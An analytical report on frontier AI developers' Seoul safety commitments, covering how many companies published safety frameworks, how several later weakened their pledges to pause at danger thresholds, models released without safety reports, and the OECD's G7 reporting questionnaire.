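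xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 takes its four main risk areas from the EU code (xAI, 2026). It now treats AI-assisted hacking as a core risk, whereas in 2025 xAI relied on basic refusals. But its passages on weapons, loss of control and acceptable risk no longer contain either numerical limit, and refer instead to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins". The law seems to have broadened the framework while making it harder for outsiders to tell whether xAI is following it.

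### Did the deadline cause the increase?

Only three signatories had a safety framework before Seoul, and nine have written one since. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes the promise to publish a framework as inspired by those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so signing did not require those three to write anything new. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish by February 2025. Of the original signatories, 13 had no framework at the time of Seoul, and seven of those have published one.

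The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. The first three frameworks appeared over about eight months. Nine more appeared in the ten months from Seoul to March 2025, compared with about four if the earlier pace had continued. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Since METR had counted all twelve by March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of that year. No other company published its first framework in the following nine months.

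Governments were asking for this kind of planning before Seoul. The British government had set out 42 safety practices for frontier developers, and researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' policies against them. But most companies still had no framework in May 2024. The EU's code is a more plausible alternative explanation, because drafts came out in November and December 2024, just before the rush to publish frameworks. But Meta had already published a framework when it declined to sign the code, and Mistral signed the code but has published no framework. Meta's case is not decisive, because the company must still comply with the EU law behind the code.

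Customer demand explains the timing less well, because business customers are unlikely to all want the same document in the same few weeks and then lose interest. IBM and Samsung both have huge numbers of customers. IBM's document covered corporate governance and Samsung's covered AI on phones, which may be closer to what customers want to read about than a plan for managing biological weapons risks.

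A deadline can also lead companies to publish documents earlier than they otherwise would have, which would produce the same rush and lull. California has required large frontier developers to publish frameworks since 1 January 2026, so the biggest American companies would have needed one within eleven months of the Paris summit even without the pledge. For them, the pledge may have affected when they published more than whether they did. It probably made more difference to companies such as Cohere and Magic, which have less reason to expect such laws to cover them. This comparison assumes that the laws would have been the same without the Seoul commitments, but Zhang and colleagues write that the companies' frameworks informed those laws.

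All twelve frameworks on METR's list come from signatories, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have none. This is weaker evidence for the pledge's effect than it seems, since some companies may have signed because they were already going to publish. Magic and Nvidia joined only three days before the deadline, and a company with a framework ready or nearly ready could sign with almost no extra work. The deadline probably led several companies to publish earlier than they would have, and perhaps led a few to publish that otherwise wouldn't have.

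### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
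| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has four and mostly covers ordinary business risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Three of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways.

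The elements found in every framework are among the least demanding. A company can promise safeguards, oversight and future updates without saying in advance what would make it delay a product. Fewer companies committed to halting, or to testing hard enough to avoid underestimating a model. We would expect this pattern if companies keep easy terms more readily than demanding ones.

METR recorded only whether an element was present. Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, graded the original sixteen signatories on the day of the deadline. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to a Midas Project release (2025). IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Zhipu are the six original signatories with no framework for severe risks. If they were the six that got an F, the other ten had all published something by the deadline.

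The Midas Project found that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. The project also found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. METR's table lists Meta as having every element, but an element can be present and still be too weak to satisfy a grader. For example, Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves the company free to decide that they cost too much.

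The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. It scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

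Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores partly reflect the standard the researchers chose. To show what was achievable, the researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where the imaginary company scored 75 percent and the median was 20. Appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors required no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

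Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so a company may do more or less than its framework says. But a framework is supposed to let others judge a company's conduct, and the researchers conclude that the current ones work better as internal planning tools. They also found that companies that had all agreed to the same eight paragraphs produced documents ranging from detailed plans to general statements about responsible AI.

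### The eight that did not publish

Nationality explains part of the pattern. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese companies has published one. But nationality does not explain everything, since South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have one signatory that published a framework and one that did not.

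Chinese companies already face other rules. Providers of public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate safety pledge in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) points out that self-governance therefore matters less in China than in the United States or Britain. This makes it easier to understand why the three Chinese signatories have not published frameworks, but it does not excuse them, because all three promised to publish. Zhang and colleagues also note that the Chinese rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks.

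A company's size explains very little about whether it has a framework. IBM and Samsung, which are among the largest signatories, have no framework for severe risks, while the start-ups Cohere and Magic do.

Distance from the frontier better explains why some companies didn't publish. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so IBM, Inflection, Samsung and TII could argue that they had nothing to cover. All the leading American developers published, but so did Naver, Cohere and G42, which were not at the frontier. A company with no frontier model could have kept the promise with a short document saying so and explaining what it would do if that changed.

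This argument has also become weaker for Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, because of a new model's hacking abilities, the company withheld the weights until vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating it. A framework would describe this kind of precaution. The delay shows that a company can take such a precaution without publishing a policy, though outsiders then cannot know in advance when it will do so again.

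The clearest consequence for the non-publishers has been bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F overall in 2026 and ranked it last of nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the institute's index penalises companies that release their weights openly, since their business customers choose the safety controls they need. It also called open models a check on the power of a few companies. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta and Nvidia have also released open weights and both have published one.

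The governments behind the pledge imposed no penalty and had never claimed the power to impose one. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The UK and Republic of Korea governments last updated their official page on 7 February 2025, when they added the new signatories. That was before the deadline, so the page cannot show which companies met it.

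Investors do not seem to have minded either. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, eleven months after missing the deadline, at a value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The missing framework evidently did not prevent the sale, though we can't rule out that it lowered the share price slightly.

Ten months after the deadline, METR still listed all twelve published frameworks, even though eight other signatories had openly failed to publish one and had gone unpunished. If publishing had put a company at a real disadvantage, some of the twelve would have had good reason to withdraw their frameworks once they saw rivals ignoring the promise. None did, which suggests that keeping a framework on a website takes little effort, or that the companies had their own reasons for wanting one.

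## The promise to stop at a danger threshold, and how companies revised it

The stop clause is harder for a company to keep than the promise to publish a safety framework, because it could require giving up the company's most valuable model. In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, the signatories promise to keep developing and deploying a model only if they judge that its remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguards can keep the risks below those thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Between February 2025 and April 2026, four leading signatories weakened the corresponding promises in their own frameworks. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

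### What stopping alone would cost

If all the leading developers stopped at once, each would lose some sales but keep its position relative to the others. A company that stops alone also loses customers to rivals that continue. It is in the same position as the company that earns 4 instead of 10 in the first payoff example.

The clause would also take effect when a pause would set a company back the most. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. If a rival had such a model, a company that stopped for six months would fall behind by a year's progress at the old pace.

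The company might not even be able to resume on its own. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the necessary security "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. A developer that made such security a condition for continuing might have to wait for a government to act.

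### How the four frameworks changed

The table lists the revisions in chronological order. The entries for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are based on the quotations in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, which compares the old and new wording.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" | The response "may involve" a hold; later, no commitment to one | February 2025; September 2025 |
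| OpenAI | Deploy only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | "Pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause | 24 February 2026; 2 April 2026 |
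| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold; "Do not release" at the high one | "Develop with Mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" | 7 April 2026 |

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It changed "would" to "may" in the month of the Seoul deadline. The institute finds no commitment to pause in the current version, dated 17 April 2026. The promise to stop developing a model is gone, but the institute's finding is slightly too harsh on deployment, because the institute also reports that Google releases a model externally only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

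OpenAI's change was smaller than it looks in the table, and the real loosening is the provision about rivals. The old limit applied to a model's score *after* safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a very capable model with strong enough safeguards. The new version sorts models by capability and then requires matching safeguards, which can lead to the same decision.

Meta's critical threshold covers a model whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or whose release could "uniquely enable" one that no safeguard would prevent in the planned setting. Meta used to promise a stop in both cases, which the institute calls the only hard halt in the old framework. The revision that weakened this promise also added loss of control over AI to the risks that Meta tests for.

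The Seoul text calls for signatories to publish their reasons for changing their approach, but Anthropic is the only company whose reasons the institute reports in its comparison of old and new wording.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic took longer than Google to drop its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

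Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened.

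Anthropic also names three things that had not gone as it hoped in 2023.

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
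- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. This is a fair point in its favour, because anyone can see what it gave up, which would be harder if it had quietly lowered its standards and claimed never to have broken a promise.

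Anthropic has made smaller changes less conspicuously. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, to exclude theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. It brought ASL-3 into force for the first time that month. Anthropic said that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time would have made the same change.

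Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research twice since version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April and July 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly due to automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress constant. The company says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. Its remaining promises to delay apply only to models above this threshold, so each new definition changes when it would have to pause.

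### Provisions that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute lists three conditions: the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and explain why it believes they are. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. Even with them, the least careful developer still influences how careful OpenAI has to be.

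Anthropic's provisions cover three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safety matches or exceeds theirs |
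| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a close race against a careless rival, when a company would lose the most by stopping. For such cases, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider pausing". It described most of that month's changes as clarifications. If it decides to go ahead largely because its models add little to the danger that others already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic must then publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

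Meta's test of whether a release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could have a similar effect, although it doesn't mention rivals. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own would not uniquely enable the catastrophe.

How good these arguments are depends on the kind of risk. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model is least protected, so a second unprotected model may add little danger once one is available. Loss of control is different because each company's system can fail separately. If five developers each independently run a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others, yet the danger falls only if some of them reduce their own share. OpenAI's condition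 that overall risk must not increase should rule out the argument in such cases, if the company applies it strictly.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have restricted models under their own frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, though it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards included classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company says it could do this alone "at reasonable costs".

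OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the "High" threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that at that threshold OpenAI's framework required safeguards against severe harm before deployment, and that OpenAI had outside testers try to break them. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, but a committee of the board can reverse that decision.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The restriction probably cost the company more, since most customers could not use its strongest model. But Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, so the stop clause did not require the restriction. OpenAI's halted rollout in September 2026 came closer to a stop, though Altman described it as pacing.

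In the ASL-3 and GPT-5 cases, each company found safeguards it considered good enough and released the model. The frameworks therefore affected conduct when following them was moderately burdensome. We can't infer from these cases what a company would do if no safeguard were good enough, which is the situation the stop clause is meant to cover.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

For the Index, seven outside experts on AI safety and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. The institute's staff collected evidence, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. The experts graded only the areas they knew well, against fixed standards, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged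 their grades within each area and then across areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
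| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Index also finds that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Four of the other five companies have no framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken. The grades are a poor guide to who has kept the stop clause, because the framework grade covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, not whether it has kept its earlier promises. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the edition that records the loss of its "Stop".

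Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, since they rest on the experts' judgement. It matters less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. "Voided" fits Meta's promise to stop and Google's promise to halt development, but "weakened" better describes the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

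One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Google and OpenAI had loosened their promises about a year before Anthropic did, and only Meta revised its promise afterwards, six weeks after Anthropic. Anthropic's change may still have made it harder to ask the others to restore what they had dropped.

### Did the companies move the goalposts?

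The panel described the changes as moving the goalposts. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the Index, Russell said companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with appropriate safety measures, and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The panel wants companies to treat the promise to pause as a red line that does not depend on what competitors do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

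Anthropic's defence is that society gains nothing if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. This can be true, but every company can make the same argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI each carry on because the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong. The argument also supports what a company would want to do for commercial reasons. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported.

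The companies already knew about competition when they signed at Seoul in 2024. By Anthropic's account, the difference by 2026 was that it had become less hopeful that governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards by the time models became dangerous. If so, its promise to stop had always relied partly on governments acting before the company had to keep it. That makes the revision easier to understand, but people who took the original promise at face value still have reason to complain.

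Whether the revisions broke the Seoul pledge depends on how one sentence is read. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text allows signatories' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve if they explain the changes publicly. The stop clause is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise that clause too. But in paragraph VI the signatories promise to adhere to "the commitments outlined in I-V", which would mean little if a company could drop any of them by publishing a reason. The more natural reading is that a company may change how it tests models and sets thresholds, but not whether it stops when it cannot make a model safe enough. On that reading, Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's current policies do not meet the pledge. OpenAI's doesn't either if the company uses its provision on rivals to exceed its own threshold. No one has the authority to settle the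 question, and the stop clause remains unchanged in the joint text.

### Why each company expected to stop alone

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the same stop clause. If each had trusted the others to keep it, none would have needed a provision for the case where it stopped alone. Competitors that never signed, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are only part of the reason for such provisions. The leading American developers were mainly competing with one another, and DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the Index in April 2026.

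A better explanation is that the signatories never promised to stop at the same point. Each sets its own thresholds, and even the harms they consider differ greatly. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's 2025 framework started at about a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's scaling policy covers threats to human existence or global stability. Even if every company kept its word, the one with the strictest threshold would stop first while the others legitimately carried on, so the pledge gave a careful company no assurance that others would stop when it did.

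The more a company would lose by stopping alone, the more confident it must be that its rivals will stop too. In the second payoff example, a company needed to be more than 75 percent confident that its rival would keep the safeguard. If the company would earn nothing by stopping alone, instead of 4, then keeping the safeguard earns 10*q* on average and dropping it still earns 9*q* + 7(1 − *q*), so the company needs to be more than 87.5 percent confident. If there are five rivals who decide independently and all must keep the safeguard, it needs to think each one more than 97 percent reliable. A signature might therefore give a company enough assurance to pause for a month of testing, but not enough to halt for an unknown length of time.

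Companies also have little evidence about one another. If Anthropic often cannot tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold, it will have even more trouble telling whether OpenAI's have. And a rival can rewrite its framework before reaching the limit, as all four companies have now done.

Anthropic has promised to delay when all its competitors have shown strong safety measures, which suggests that it sees itself in the second game, where a company does better by keeping the safeguard if others keep it. But a company in the first game could make the same promise without giving anything up if it expected the condition never to be met. Nothing has yet tested which description is right.

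In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, paused at the same time, on terms that others could verify. None of them defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so their proposals still lack the common threshold that was missing at Seoul.

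## Public safety reports: releases without them, and the G7 reporting system

A company gives up far less by publishing a safety report on a new model than by holding the model back. Companies promised such reports in the White House commitments of 2023, again at Seoul, and under a code of conduct that the G7, a group of large democracies, issued in October 2023. Yet in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without one. In April of that year, Google and OpenAI answered a long public questionnaire about how they follow the G7 code. The safety reports and the questionnaire cover many of the same topics, but only the questionnaire had set questions, a deadline and a named recipient.

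### Three releases without a report

| Model | Release | First report | Delay | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No report planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days | An adviser denied that xAI had skipped safety tests |

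Google claimed Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google would collect feedback from a limited release and publish the card at the production launch. But according to TIME, Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

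In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared Google's conduct with its White House and Seoul promises and with the G7 code, which calls for public reports on systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks, but it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

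The card came out a week after their article. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. The additions mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

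In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The 28 April results were presumably the report "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had replaced the sentence with a statement that it might update its cards from time to time. A regular schedule would have been a change for Google. According to Dataconomy, the policy specialist Thomas Woodside pointed out that the company had last published such results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

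Whether Google broke its word is less clear than the critics suggest. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a date, so Google can argue that a report 22 days late still counts. On that reading, though, a company could publish after most users had moved on to the next model. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argues in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google "explicitly violated" the Seoul promise on outsiders by not saying whether governments had tested the model. This complaint is stronger, but the promise does not clearly require an explanation for each model, and Google had described outside testing of earlier ones.

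OpenAI's defence fits the wording of the pledges better. When it launched GPT-4.1, it said the model beat some of its existing models, particularly at programming. The next day, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get a separate system card. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. That puts GPT-4.1 outside the Seoul commitments, and outside the White House pledge too unless "current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023. The defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI alone decided which models count. It also did not apply to Deep Research, a research tool that OpenAI launched in February 2025, and whose report, like Google's, came 22 days late.

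xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models. The next day Willison pointed out that it had no model card. xAI had never signed the White House pledge, but at Seoul it had endorsed public reporting as good practice. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI.

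Employees of rival companies also criticised xAI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that it had released the model without documenting any safety tests, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that Google and OpenAI had their own problems but at least tested their models before release and recorded the findings, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism noted that nobody outside xAI could tell who was right. A published report would have helped to settle this.

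xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, the day on which the company also published its final safety framework. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no safety report existed, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI put it online later than the date suggests. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as the company's first model card and calls it disappointing.

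### The letter to Google

Journalists, a blogger, activists and competitors' employees noticed these lapses, but none of them had any authority over the companies. PauseAI planned a protest of more than 100 people for 30 June 2025. Two months later its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust".

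Press reports gave the number of signatories as 60 British lawmakers. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, of whom 14 sit in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It was a broad group, drawn from more than ten parties, but it included only 14 of the 650 members of the chamber that decides whether Britain regulates AI. They asked Google to:

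- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google responded that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that it had also shared the model with the testing companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Reporters had been asking about government testing since April, and Google admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model, so the problem is more serious than a late document.

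Google did better with its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. A reader's comment on Zvi's blog noted that this time Google had published the model card and safety results with the release. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, covers five areas of risk and gives both internal and external findings. On hacking, for example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one.

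The campaigners claim some credit. *One year of PauseAI UK* states that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. Google's report still did not name its outside safety testers, but in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. That meets part of the third request. Google does not appear to have adopted the proposed definition of deployment or published a timetable.

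The letter may have helped, but EU law is at least as good an explanation. EU duties for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, between the two releases. In its Gemini 3 report, Google also calls its process "systemic risk assessment", the term used in the EU law.

### Later releases, and what a late report saves

OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026. But xAI again provided no model card when it launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026, exactly a year after Grok 4, according to the trade outlet Forkast. xAI may have added one later. If it did not, it repeated the lapse after California had made such reports legally required.

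For a few months in 2025, breaches seemed to be spreading, as they can in a coordination game. OpenAI lapsed in February and Google in March, and further breaches followed with GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Google and OpenAI then went back to publishing reports on release day, while xAI apparently did not. This looks more like each company following its own policy than like a shared norm holding or collapsing.

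The episodes also show that the burden of a report depends on when it is due. A company that must publish on launch day may have to postpone the launch until the report is ready. Being allowed to publish three weeks later removes almost all of that burden. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it only had to write up the results, and releasing the model first saved it time. Days after the release, it announced that it wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap". Google and xAI did eventually publish reports, but not on release day, and the pledges set no date.

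### How the G7 questionnaire works

The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, named after Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, is voluntary, and at first nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor companies' compliance, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot that year, the OECD opened its reporting system on 7 February 2025 and set a deadline of 15 April for the first reports.

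The questionnaire covers how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, reports to the public, governs itself, labels AI-generated content and supports safety research. Most answers are free text. On public reporting, the OECD asks whether the organisation publishes "clear and understandable" reports on its systems' capabilities and limits, how often it updates them and how they reflect significant new releases. It also asks what kinds of test results the reports include.

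The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and to file again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check them. It warns readers that taking part does not certify an organisation's practices or its compliance with the code. Organisations that exaggerate or stop filing face no penalty.

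The OECD's questionnaire is still an improvement on the White House pledge, which had no common form for reporting. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question.

### Who answered

When the G7 reporting system opened, thirteen companies had committed to filing reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, and all thirteen did. Going by the OECD's publication dates, seven reports appeared by the deadline and five more within the next eight days. Amazon's appeared on 31 October, more than six months late.

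In May 2026 the OECD launched a simplified form, intended especially to help smaller companies take part. The OECD said more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026, up to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 25 | 35 |
| Organisations filing for the first time | 25 | 19 |
| Companies that had pledged to file | 13 | More than 50 |
| Seoul signatories that filed | 5 | 5 |

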